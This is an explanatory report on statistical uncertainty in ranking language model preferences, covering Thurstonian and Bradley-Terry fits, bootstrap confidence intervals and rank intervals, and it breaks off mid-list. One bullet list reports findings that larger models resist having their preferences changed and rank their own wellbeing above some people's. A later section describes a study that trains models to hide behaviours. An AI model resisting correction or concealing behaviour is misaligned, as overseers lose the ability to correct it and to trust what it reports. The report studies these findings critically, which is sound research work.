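# Reporting uncertainty in language model preferences: distributions, confidence intervals and rank intervals

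## How answers from a language model become a ranking of its values

Preference elicitation makes a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose between options to measure what it favours. Researchers write short descriptions of states of the world, which this literature calls outcomes. They show the model two outcomes at a time, record which one it picks, and fit a number to each outcome so that the numbers predict the picks. Sorting the outcomes by their numbers gives a ranking. The statistics behind this method go back at least to 1927, when Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment.

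Such a ranking is an estimate based on a limited number of answers to a limited number of questions in one wording. A second run of the same study would probably put some outcomes in a different order. Reporting the uncertainty means publishing each number and rank with the range of values consistent with the data.

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It was released in February 2025, and a revised version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Utility Engineering* concludes that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Other researchers use the same kind of data with a weaker notion of preference. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young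 (2026) mean only that a model behaves as if its choices came from preference orderings, and they make no claim about the mechanism. This weaker notion is enough for the statistics in the rest of this report.

### From a question to a preference probability

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They presented the model with two at a time, described as observations about the state of the world, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The outcomes were labeled Option A and Option B, and the model was instructed to respond with only one of the two letters. This is a forced choice because the prompt included no option to call the outcomes equal or to decline.

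Language models generate text by random sampling, so the same question can get different answers. The researchers therefore ask about each pair of outcomes 20 times, at the default sampling temperature of 1.0. Outcome x comes first in ten of the questions, and outcome y comes first in the other ten. Swapping the order guards against position effects, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears, regardless of its content. A model that always answers "A" picks x every time x comes first and never when y does, so it picks x half the time overall, which the researchers treat as indifference.

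The preference probability of x over y is the share of the 20 answers that choose x, so it moves in steps of 0.05. A model that picks at random each time and a model that always answers "A" both end up near 0.5, so this probability can't be used to tell them apart.

### From probabilities to utilities

The next step replaces thousands of preference probabilities with one fitted utility per outcome. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). At each comparison the model draws a utility for x and another for y, and the higher draw wins. The first version of the paper states the assumption that makes this tractable: the two draws are independent. Their difference is then also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y), and the chance that it exceeds zero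 is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose μ(x) = 1.0, μ(y) = 0.4, σ(x) = 0.6 and σ(y) = 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts 14 or 15 answers out of 20 for x. The prediction depends on the variances as well as the means. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula predicts x 92% of the time, but if σ(x) is 3 instead, it predicts x only 63% of the time. The final ranking sorts outcomes by μ alone, so the rank of an outcome with a large variance looks as definite as any other.

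Some studies give every outcome the same variance. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies this special case as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which tracks how preferences differ between versions of a model, fixes σ at 1 throughout. Fixing σ halves the number of parameters but assumes that all outcomes are equally noisy.

The common alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome a single score s and no variance:

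P(x ≻ y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), an acoustics paper, presents the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models as the logistic and probit versions of one family. It fits scores by maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the recorded answers most probable. The two models often produce similar orderings, but their scores are in different units. A preference probability of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of about 0.97 in Bradley–Terry scores, compared with 0.6 in the Thurstonian example above.

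In both models, only differences between utilities are meaningful. Adding 5 to every μ leaves each predicted probability unchanged, as does multiplying every μ and every σ by 3 in the Thurstonian model with free variances. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero and a unit by convention. Chawla and colleagues centre their scores so that they sum to zero, and fixing σ at 1 sets the unit. An interval around a single utility depends on the choice of zero, whereas an interval around the difference between two outcomes' utilities does not. The sign of a utility also depends on that choice, so it is not informative by itself.

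In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) ran the pipeline on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios and found utilities from −9.65 to +6.62, with the portrayal of Western culture as superior at the bottom. He writes that the model strongly rejects such scenarios, but the fit supports only the weaker claim that the model ranks them far below the others in the set. Because the scale is centred, some scenarios would have positive utilities even if all 144 were objectionable.

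Autenrieth's published table also shows why a ranking needs intervals. The scenarios ranked second to fifth have utilities of 5.17, 5.15, 5.15 and 5.07, a spread of 0.10 on a scale more than 16 units long. The table has no intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether the utilities of the second and fifth scenarios really differ.

### Which pairs the model sees

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about each one 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 pairs, or 7% of them. They choose the pairs adaptively, in rounds:

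1. Link the outcomes at random so that each appears in two pairs, which makes 500 pairs. Query these and fit the Thurstonian model.
2. Among the pairs not yet queried, find those whose fitted means lie closest together (the bottom 10%) and whose outcomes have had the fewest comparisons so far (the bottom 20%).
3. Draw up to 500 pairs at random from that group. If the group is too small, loosen both thresholds by a factor of 1.5, and fill any remaining places with random pairs.
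4. Query the new pairs, refit on everything, and repeat.

The budget is 2N log₂N pairs, which gives 8,965 for N = 500 outcomes. Since each pair involves two outcomes, an average outcome appears in about 36 comparisons, or about 720 answers. The fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome, which leaves about nine pairs per parameter.

The procedure concentrates its queries on close calls, where a ranking is hardest to get right. Because the early estimates determine which pairs are queried next, chance variation in the early answers also affects which data are collected. An optional last stage adds "pseudolabels", the fitted model's confident predictions for pairs that were never queried, before one final fit. Any interval that counted these predictions as observations would be too narrow.

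Other studies have divided their budgets differently:

| Study | Outcomes | Pairs compared | Answers per pair | Choice model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 | 8,965 (7%) | 20 | Thurstonian, free variances |
| *Pre-training interventions* | 500 | 12,500 (10%) | Probabilities read from the model directly | Thurstonian, σ = 1 |
| Autenrieth | 144 | 10,296 (all) | 10 | Thurstonian, free variances |
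| Chawla and colleagues | 50 per task | 1,225 (all) | Repeated samples in 8 conditions | Bradley–Terry and mixtures of it |

To check the fit, Mazeika and colleagues test the utilities on randomly chosen pairs held out from the fitting. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the utilities predict the favoured outcome in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. This is good evidence of a broad order but much weaker evidence about neighbouring ranks, because two outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are 167 places apart on average, and pairs that far apart are mostly easy to predict.

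### What Utility Engineering claimed

The paper draws a long list of conclusions from these utilities, which were fitted for 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. Many of the conclusions concern a trend with "scale", measured by a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

- Utilities predict the choices of more capable models better, with a correlation of 0.756 between MMLU score and accuracy on held-out pairs.
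- Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fall below 1% in the largest models.
- Simple classifiers can read an outcome's utility from the internal activations of larger models.
- More capable models rate a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average of its possible results.
- They increasingly value some states as means to later ones.
- Asked open-ended questions, the largest models name their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.
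- The utilities of different models become more alike as capability rises.
- Models cluster tightly in their preferences over 150 US policy proposals.
- GPT-4o's utilities imply unequal values for human lives, depending on country and religion.
- GPT-4o ranks its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.
- Larger models discount future money along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to.
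- Their utilities run against coercive power, and align moderately with non-coercive power and with the spread of AIs like themselves.
- Larger models are less favourable to having their preferences changed later.
- Fine-tuning one small model on the votes of a simulated citizen assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

In the checklist that NeurIPS has authors fill in, Mazeika and colleagues answered yes to the item on error bars and explained that most major analysis results use "bootstrap-estimated confidence intervals", which come from refitting on resampled data. None of the figure captions or method sections describes such an interval, gives its confidence level, or specifies whether the authors resampled answers, pairs, outcomes or models. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should state which kind of variability an error bar captures. The correlations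 and accuracies in the captions and the text are single values.

The February 2025 version of the paper reports that alignment with non-coercive power rises slightly with scale, based on a correlation of 0.327. In the NeurIPS version, the correlation is 0.120 and the caption says there is no trend. If the first figure rests on 23 models, its standard 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.65, which includes both zero and the later value. The claim about coherence has stronger support, since the interval around its correlation of 0.756 runs from about 0.50 to 0.89. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the models as independent, although most of the 23 belong to two families, Llama and Qwen.

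### Where the uncertainty comes from

Sampling is the most familiar source of uncertainty. If a model picks x in 14 of 20 answers, the estimated preference probability is 0.70, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 0.48 to 0.85. This standard interval treats the answers as independent draws with one fixed chance of picking x. Because it includes 0.5, the answers for that pair alone are not enough to tell which outcome the model favours. The utilities are fitted to many pairs together, so they vary less from sample to sample than any single pair's probability.

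The choice of pairs is another source of uncertainty. With a different random start, the adaptive procedure would choose other comparisons and produce somewhat different utilities. Autenrieth removed this source by asking about all 10,296 pairs, which is feasible for 144 scenarios but expensive for 500. The outcomes are also a selection from everything one could have asked about, and *Pre-training interventions* accounts for this by resampling the items 1,000 times.

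A third source is the wording of the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues asked about observations and the states they imply, while Autenrieth asked, in German, which of two states the model would prefer. A model may answer these questions differently. The prompt also doesn't specify what the model should assume about the world. Mazeika and colleagues note in their limitations that a model which already believes cancer has been cured may give the news of a cure a low utility. Chawla and colleagues gave their models every pair in four wordings and both orders, which at least makes the effect of wording measurable.

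The standard set-up asks each question on its own, while a deployed model makes choices in the middle of a task, such as writing a news article. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted utilities matter during such tasks. They fitted rankings for seven newer models, with a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome over the text for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Text written after a plain request to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the judges could detect better work. A ranking can therefore be very consistent in forced choices and have no detectable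 effect on how well a model does its work.

The parsing rules that turn text into recorded choices are another source of uncertainty, and one that is easy to overlook. Chawla and colleagues discard answers that they cannot parse, while Zhou and Ackerman count each one as half a vote for each option. If a model gives 12 answers for x, 4 for y and 4 refusals, the preference probability for x is 0.75 under the first rule and 0.70 under the second. The difference grows with the refusal rate, and refusals are most likely on the morally loaded pairs that attract the most attention.

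Finally, the choice model may be wrong. The Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models both assume one underlying order plus noise. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks and, in nearly all cases, rejected the hypothesis of a single order with the same kind of noise on every item. They attribute this to a language model's answers mixing several orders, each consistent in itself. If so, a single fitted utility is an average over those orders, and collecting more answers only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

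### What a confidence interval covers

If researchers repeated a whole study many times under the same conditions and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% is the success rate of the procedure, not the probability that a particular interval is right, although people often read it that way.

A confidence interval covers only what would vary between imagined repetitions under "the same conditions". For the 14 answers out of 20, a repetition means putting the same question to the same model another 20 times, with the same wording, context and parsing rule. The interval therefore doesn't account for changes in any of these. Suppose the model picks x with probability 0.70 under one phrasing and 0.45 under another. With 2,000 answers to the first phrasing, the interval narrows to roughly 0.68 to 0.72. This is a correct and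 precise estimate for that phrasing, but it doesn't show that the preference reverses under the other. For the interval to account for variation in phrasing, a study has to sample phrasings and let them vary between repetitions.

Any published interval reflects only some sources of variation. Zhou and Ackerman report that they obtained their interval of 48.7 to 53.6 by resampling combinations of model, task and outcome domain, so it reflects how much the result varies across those combinations. It does not cover variation from using a different panel of judges or a different form of incentive.

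Calculating an interval also involves assuming that the choice model is correct. If the answers come from two preference orders and the analyst fits only one, the interval surrounds the best single compromise between them, and it can be narrow even though no individual answer follows that compromise. The 95% level also applies to each interval separately, not to the whole ranking. Among 500 such intervals, about 25 will miss their true values even if every assumption holds, and the analyst can't tell from the data which ones.

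## Bootstrap confidence intervals for fitted utilities

Repeating a study would show how much its results vary, but rerunning the pipeline of Mazeika and colleagues just once on a single model would take about 179,300 answers. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, instead resamples the data already collected. If the data resemble the population they came from, samples drawn from the data will vary about as much as fresh samples from the population would.

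### The procedure

For utilities fitted to forced choices, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the unit to resample: single answers, whole pairs, outcomes or prompts.
2. Draw units at random with replacement until the resample has as many units as the original data. Some units will appear several times, and in a large data set about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Refit the choice model to the resample, with the same settings as the original fit.
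4. Put the new utilities on the same scale as the old ones, with the same zero and the same unit.
5. Store the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two utilities, and return to step 2.
6. After 1,000 rounds or more, sort the stored values. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The procedure needs no new answers from the model, only computing time for the refits. It is common on leaderboards, which rank language models by the quality of their answers. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 rounds with a Bradley–Terry model to get 95% intervals for ten models. With so few rounds, the lower limit depends on the two or three smallest values and can shift noticeably if the analyst runs the bootstrap again. It is more stable with 1,000 rounds, because about 25 values lie below it.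 Reports also need to state the confidence level, which varies between papers. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which ranks models by how well they invent visual ideas, gives the 5th and 95th percentiles. These form a 90% interval, which is about 16% narrower than a 95% interval from the same data.

### A worked example

Suppose a model picks outcome A over outcome B in 13 of 20 answers. The estimated preference probability is 0.65, and its standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20), or about 0.107. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.86.

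If we set the variance of the difference between the two outcomes' utilities to one, the Thurstonian formula reduces to p = Φ(gap), so the utility gap is Φ⁻¹(0.65), or 0.39. Converting the ends of the interval gives a range from about −0.15 to 1.08. This range includes zero, so these 20 answers don't show which outcome the model favours. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as probabilities approach one.

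The bootstrap gives nearly the same result. Each resample draws 20 answers with replacement from the 13 As and 7 Bs. The 2.5th percentile of the number of As is 9 and the 97.5th is 17, which correspond to gaps of −0.13 and 1.04.

These figures depend on the utility scale. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives each outcome a variance of one, so the difference has a variance of two and every gap is √2 times as large. On that scale, the same 13 answers give a gap of 0.54, with an interval from −0.21 to 1.52.

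More answers narrow the interval. If the model keeps choosing A 65% of the time, the results are:

| Answers | Times A chosen | 95% interval for the probability | 95% interval for the utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 0.44 to 0.86 | −0.15 to 1.08 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.01 to 0.83 |
| 80 | 52 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.69 |
| 200 | 130 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 1,300 | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

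Halving the interval's width takes four times as many answers. At this preference probability, about 40 answers are enough for the interval to exclude zero, but a preference closer to 50% would need many more.

If A usually beats C and B usually loses to C, that is evidence that A has the higher utility, even if the model never compared A and B directly. In the 500-outcome study, an average outcome has about 720 answers. If all of those were close calls, the variances were known and the Thurstonian model held exactly, the standard error of one utility would be about 0.05. The 95% interval for the difference between two utilities would then extend about 0.13 on either side of the estimate, which is much narrower than the direct comparison alone could give. Indirect comparisons add this precision only under the assumption that one set of utilities explains all the choices.

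### Why sigma is not a standard error

The Thurstonian model gives every outcome a spread, σ, which describes how much the outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. Drawing μ ± σ as an error bar would be a mistake, because σ is not the standard error of μ, which describes how far the estimate of μ is likely to be from its true value.

More data shrinks the standard error but not the variance. In the example above, the variance of the difference is 1 whether the model gives 20 answers or 2,000, because the model is equally inconsistent in both cases. The standard error of the gap falls from about 0.29 to about 0.03. An outcome can therefore have a large σ and a precisely estimated mean, if the model is erratic about it and the researchers asked many times. The reverse is also possible. When σ is fitted, it is also an estimate, and the bootstrap can give it its own interval. If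 the analyst instead fixes σ at 1 for every outcome, bars of μ ± σ all have the same length and don't show how precisely each mean was estimated.

### Why to report differences

Only differences between utilities affect the predictions, so every refit needs a rule that fixes the zero. One common rule makes the utilities sum to zero, as *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) does. Another sets the utility of one outcome, the anchor, to zero. The choice changes the intervals but not the fit.

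Suppose the estimated utilities of three outcomes have independent errors, with standard errors of 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.40 for C, which the model has rarely compared with other outcomes. If A is the anchor, its interval has zero width by construction and the standard error of B is 0.14. If C is the anchor, the same data give C an interval of zero width, although it is the least precisely measured outcome, and the standard errors of A and B both rise to 0.41. The standard error of the difference between A and B is 0.14 with either anchor, because the anchor's error cancels.

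The general formula is

Var(μ(x) − μ(y)) = Var(μ(x)) + Var(μ(y)) − 2 Cov(μ(x), μ(y))

A table of separate intervals omits the last term, so readers can't use it to work out the interval for a difference. Suppose B's utility is 0.50 higher than A's in the example, with C as the anchor. The separate intervals for A and B each extend 0.81 either side of the estimate, so they overlap heavily. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.22 to 0.78, which is clear evidence that the model ranks B higher.

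Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether two utilities differ. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, while the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at 2.8. Raju and colleagues use the overlap test to define the "separability" of a leaderboard, the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap, which is 84.4% for their benchmark. To bootstrap an interval for the difference, the analyst can subtract the two utilities within each resample and take percentiles of the differences. This accounts for the covariance between the utilities without a formula. For a long list of outcomes, analysts can publish differences from one well-measured reference outcome and release the resampled utilities so that readers can compute any other difference.

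### Which unit to resample

The choice of unit decides what the interval means.

| Unit | What stays fixed | What the interval lets one conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Pairs, outcomes and prompts | How much the utilities would change if the same model answered the same questions again |
| Pairs | Outcomes and prompts | How much they would change with a different selection of pairs from the same outcomes |
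| Outcomes | Prompts | Whether a summary of the utilities would hold for other outcomes of the same kind |
| Prompts | Pairs and outcomes | Whether the result would hold under other prompts of the same kind |

Resampling answers supports the narrowest claim and usually gives the narrowest interval. The resampling should preserve the study's design, which here means drawing ten answers from those with A first and ten from those with B first. Suppose the 13 answers for A consist of all ten with A first and three of the ten with B first. Resampling the two orders separately gives an interval of about 0.51 to 0.79 for the share of answers choosing A, while mixing them gives about 0.44 to 0.86.

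Resampling pairs also picks up a source of error that more answers cannot remove. The model's true preference for a particular pair may differ from what the fitted utilities predict, perhaps because the two descriptions interact in some way. If these deviations have a standard deviation τ, the observed share of n answers varies around the prediction with variance of roughly

p(1 − p)/n + τ²

Let p be 0.5 and τ be 0.10. The standard deviation is 0.150 with 20 answers per pair and 0.106 with 200. Doubling the number of pairs, with 20 answers each, reduces the error of a fitted utility by the same proportion as this tenfold increase, but needs only a fifth as many answers. An interval from resampled answers includes only the p(1 − p)/n term, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows, while an interval from resampled pairs also includes τ².

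The bootstrap can also resample outcomes. Any given outcome is then missing from about 37% of the resamples, so this method doesn't produce an ordinary confidence interval for that outcome's utility. It is suited to statistics computed over the whole list, such as the average strength of preference or a correlation between two models, when the claim extends beyond the particular outcomes the researchers wrote.

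Prompts are the right unit to resample when the claim is about the model's preferences in general and not about one wording. All answers to a prompt then enter or leave the resample together. Leaderboard studies follow the same principle. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* resamples whole tasks, and *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), which ranks summarisation methods, resamples whole documents. Few preference studies have enough prompts to do this well. The four wordings that Chawla and colleagues used allow only 35 different resamples, too few for reliable percentiles.

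### Simulating answers from the fitted model

The ordinary bootstrap resamples the real answers, while the parametric bootstrap simulates new ones. The analyst fits the model to the real answers, uses it to predict a preference probability for each pair, then repeatedly simulates 20 answers per pair from those probabilities and refits the model to them.

For a single pair fitted on its own, the two methods are identical, since drawing from 13 As and 7 Bs is the same as simulating with p = 0.65. They differ once a choice model ties the pairs together. If the utilities fitted to all the data predict 0.80 for this pair, the parametric bootstrap simulates answers around 0.80, even though the language model chose A in 65% of its answers. Because this method assumes the choice model is true, its intervals leave out the deviations that τ represents, which an ordinary bootstrap over pairs retains.

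The same property makes simulation useful for testing the choice model. Chawla and colleagues simulate 1,000 data sets from a null model, keeping the real number of comparisons for each pair, and count how often the simulated answers violate transitivity at least as much as the real ones. This tests whether a model of this kind could have produced the data, but it doesn't provide an interval for any utility.

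A faster method avoids refitting. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* draws sets of scores from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with their estimated covariance, and counts how often each model takes each rank. This assumes that the errors are approximately normal, which is reasonable when data is plentiful and answers are balanced, but not when many answers are unanimous.

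### Where the method breaks down

If a model picks A in all 20 answers, every resample of those answers also contains 20 As, so the bootstrap interval for the probability of picking A runs from 1 to 1 and shows no uncertainty. An exact binomial interval runs from 0.83 to 1, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.96 or more. Unanimous or nearly unanimous pairs are common in this field. Mazeika and colleagues report an average confidence of 90.3% for GPT-4o, which means the favoured outcome typically gets about 18 of the 20 answers.

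Comparisons with other outcomes usually keep the fitted utilities finite, but an outcome that wins every answer in every pair has no finite maximum-likelihood utility in a Bradley–Terry model. The software will then return a large number that depends on when the optimiser stops. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* keeps the utilities finite by adding a penalty on large scores. With such a penalty, the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest utilities depend partly on its strength, which the study should report. Makur and Singh's theory excludes such cases by assuming that every preference probability is at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

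At temperature zero, the model always picks its most probable next word, so it gives the same answer each time, apart from small numerical variations. Twenty repeats then contain about as much information as one, and resampling them gives an interval of zero width for every pair. When researchers read the answer probabilities directly from the model, there are no sampled answers to resample. In both cases, the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs, outcomes and prompts, so the analyst has to resample one of those.

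Makur and Singh also require the set of compared pairs to be fixed in advance, independently of the answers. Mazeika and colleagues violate this requirement by choosing pairs adaptively, so that early answers influence which pairs come later. The ordinary bootstrap reuses the pairs from the one real run, and it is hard to know in advance whether its intervals will be too narrow or too wide.

The most direct remedy is to run the whole procedure several times with different random starts, which takes a full set of new queries each time. A parametric bootstrap can imitate this without new queries, since the fitted model can simulate answers for any pair the algorithm selects, but only if the choice model is right. A third option is to avoid adaptive selection. Autenrieth asked about every possible pair, so an ordinary bootstrap of his data would not have this problem.

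Intervals are also too narrow when the analyst treats related prompts as independent. Suppose a study asks about one pair in ten wordings, with 20 answers to each, and the model picks A in 130 of the 200 answers. Treating these as 200 independent answers gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.72. If the true preference probability varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.15, the correct interval is about 0.54 to 0.76. Resampling whole wordings would approximately recover this interval. If the ten wordings are minor edits of two templates, even the wider interval is too narrow, because the study has sampled only two ways of asking. The unit to resample is then the template, and two templates are too few for any resampling method to give a useful interval.

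### How much 20 answers per pair leave uncertain

Based on preliminary experiments, Mazeika and colleagues write that 20 answers per pair identify the utilities precisely and that more would have "minimal impact on the resulting utilities". Their own sensitivity check casts some doubt on this. They refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at different temperatures and with different numbers of answers per prompt, then correlated the fitted means. The correlations across temperatures exceed 0.99. The means for GPT-4o were more sensitive to the number of answers, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that this number matters more than temperature. They show the correlations across numbers of answers only as a heatmap and do not discuss their values in the text.

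The two statements can both be true, because the sensitivity may arise mostly below 20 answers, with little change above that. Extra answers also don't reduce deviations specific to a pair or a wording, so the utilities could stabilize while considerable uncertainty remains.

Even when two fits correlate very highly, individual outcomes can be many places off in the ranking. Suppose two independent fits of 500 normally distributed utilities correlate at 0.99. Each fit then has a typical error of about a tenth of the standard deviation of the utilities. Near the middle of the ranking, where outcomes are crowded together, an error of that size corresponds to about 20 places.

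Another result from Mazeika and colleagues shows how much noise 20 answers contain. A simulated model that picks at random should have an average confidence of 50%, but they measured 58.7%. Nearly all of the excess is sampling noise, because 20 coin flips rarely split exactly ten to ten and the measure counts whichever side is ahead.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence about neighbouring ranks. Zhou and Ackerman checked their fits this way, requiring an accuracy of at least 0.85, and all 28 passed. Their main experiment is partly protected against imprecise utilities because it compares outcomes from the top third of a ranking with outcomes from the bottom third. Small errors in a utility will rarely move an outcome from one of these groups to the other.

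### The grafting study

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* describes its bootstrap in enough detail to show what a published interval covers. The study compares two methods of giving a model new beliefs by training it on synthetic documents. The usual method, which the study calls native training, trains the finished chat model. Grafting trains an earlier version, from before the model learned to follow instructions, and adds the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The researchers wanted to know which method damages the model's other preferences less.

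Their measure, "μ-decisiveness", was the average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1| over all 124,750 pairs of items, with P calculated from the fitted utilities. It is multiplied by 100 here, so a pair with a fitted probability of 0.5 contributes 0 and a pair with 0.9 contributes 80.

The intervals come from 1,000 resamples of the items, with the utilities refitted on the comparisons among the drawn items and decisiveness recalculated each time. The resamples are paired, so the grafted and native models get the same items in each round, and the interval is for the difference in decisiveness between them. Pairing removes variation that affects both models equally, such as the effect of an unusually easy set of items.

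The researchers trained models to have four hidden behaviours, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. In Llama-3.3-70B, decisiveness was 84.8 before this training, and afterwards averaged 73.3 with grafting and 41.6 with native training, a difference of 31.6 points (95% interval 31.2 to 32.8). A second stage of training then taught the models to conceal the behaviour. With one method of concealment, the advantage of grafting fell to 11.9 points (11.1 to 12.3), and with the other, the native models scored 7.8 points higher (7.4 to 8.1).

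In the smaller model, Qwen3-14B, grafting preserved 8.4 points more decisiveness than the other training method for the animal-welfare behaviour, with an interval from 7.1 to 10.3. After the second method of concealment, the difference was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2, so those data do not show which training method was better.

These intervals are narrow partly because they leave out some sources of uncertainty. According to the study, they depend on the adaptively chosen comparisons, treat the items as interchangeable, make no adjustment for the number of comparisons tested, and do not cover order effects or variation between training runs. Differences between behaviours add further uncertainty. For Qwen3-14B after the first stage, the advantage of grafting was 8.4, 6.5, 16.5 and 13.3 points for the four behaviours. A standard 95% interval that treats these four as a sample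 of possible behaviours runs from about 4 to 18 points. It still favours grafting, but it is several times as wide as the interval for animal welfare alone because it concerns whether grafting would help with a new behaviour.

The resampling unit is also described inconsistently, as items in the methods appendix and as preference pairs in the captions of the results tables. The difference matters because resampling items would support a claim about other items, while resampling pairs would support a claim about other comparisons of the same items.

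All of these intervals are for a summary of 500 utilities, so they don't show whether a model prefers one particular item to another. The same kind of bootstrap could address that question with pairs as the unit, if the analyst stored the difference between the two utilities in every round.

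## Rank intervals for outcomes

The rank of an outcome is one plus the number of outcomes with higher utility:

rank(x) = 1 + #{ y : μ(y) > μ(x) }

Under this definition, two outcomes that tie for first place both have rank 1, and the next has rank 3. Other conventions give tied outcomes the average or the worst of the positions they share. Exact ties are rare among fitted utilities, but the true utilities of two outcomes may be too close to tell apart with any realistic amount of data.

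A small error in an outcome's estimated utility can cause a large error in its rank. The rank changes only when the estimate passes another outcome's, so the effect of an error depends on how close together the nearby estimates are. In Autenrieth's table of teaching scenarios, adding 0.11 to the utility of the fifth scenario would move it up to second. An outcome whose utility is far from the others could keep its rank despite a much larger error.

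### League tables and bootstrapped ranks

Statisticians first studied this problem in league tables of schools and hospitals. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued that any ranking of institutions should come with intervals on the ranks. They proposed simulating many plausible sets of scores, ranking the institutions in each set, and reporting the range that contains 95% of each institution's simulated ranks.

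In a sample of 75 English schools and colleges, about two-thirds of all pairs were too close to separate, even after adjustment for the students' earlier exam results. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that rankings can be used to identify institutions at the extremes for closer study, but not to judge any institution definitively. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter studied live birth rates and called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance".

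The same idea is easy to apply to fitted utilities. The analyst ranks the outcomes within each bootstrap refit and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each outcome's rank. But this method fails when utilities are close together, as Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*.

Suppose two outcomes, A and B, have the same true utility. Over many repetitions of the study, each would come first half the time. But in any single study the two estimates differ by chance, and the resamples vary around those estimates. A comes first in about 84% of the resamples if its estimate is one standard error of the difference above B's, and in about 98% if it is two standard errors above. Across studies, the percentage of resamples in which A comes first is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. More data doesn't bring it closer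 to 50, because the chance gap between the estimates and the standard error shrink at the same rate.

The error gets worse with more outcomes. Hall and Miller work through a case with five tied items, where an item's estimated rank should average 3 with a variance of 2. If one item's estimate is one standard error too high and the others are exactly right, the bootstrap gives that item an average rank of 1.95 with a variance of 1.4. The bootstrap ranks are biased and too tightly clustered.

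In a long list of outcomes, the bootstrap interval can miss an outcome's true rank almost every time. Suppose 500 outcomes have nearly identical utilities, and one is higher than the rest by a negligible amount. That outcome's true rank is 1, but its estimated rank could be anywhere from 1 to 500, and the bootstrap interval would include 1 in only about 2% of studies.

The bootstrap works when the gaps between utilities are large compared with their standard errors. When the gaps are smaller, Hall and Miller suggest drawing resamples smaller than the original data, which makes the resampled ranks more variable. They tried this on a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that averaged more than 14 places wide. With resamples about a third of the original size, the intervals were 58% longer on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible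 ranks. The analyst has to choose the resample size, and the method can still fail for gaps that are neither clearly large nor negligible.

### Counting the differences that are certain

A better method avoids resampling ranks altogether. An outcome's rank depends only on which differences between utilities are positive and which are negative, so the analyst can first find intervals for the differences and then count. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe the procedure, which Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed:

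1. Estimate the utilities and their covariance matrix, for instance from bootstrap refits.
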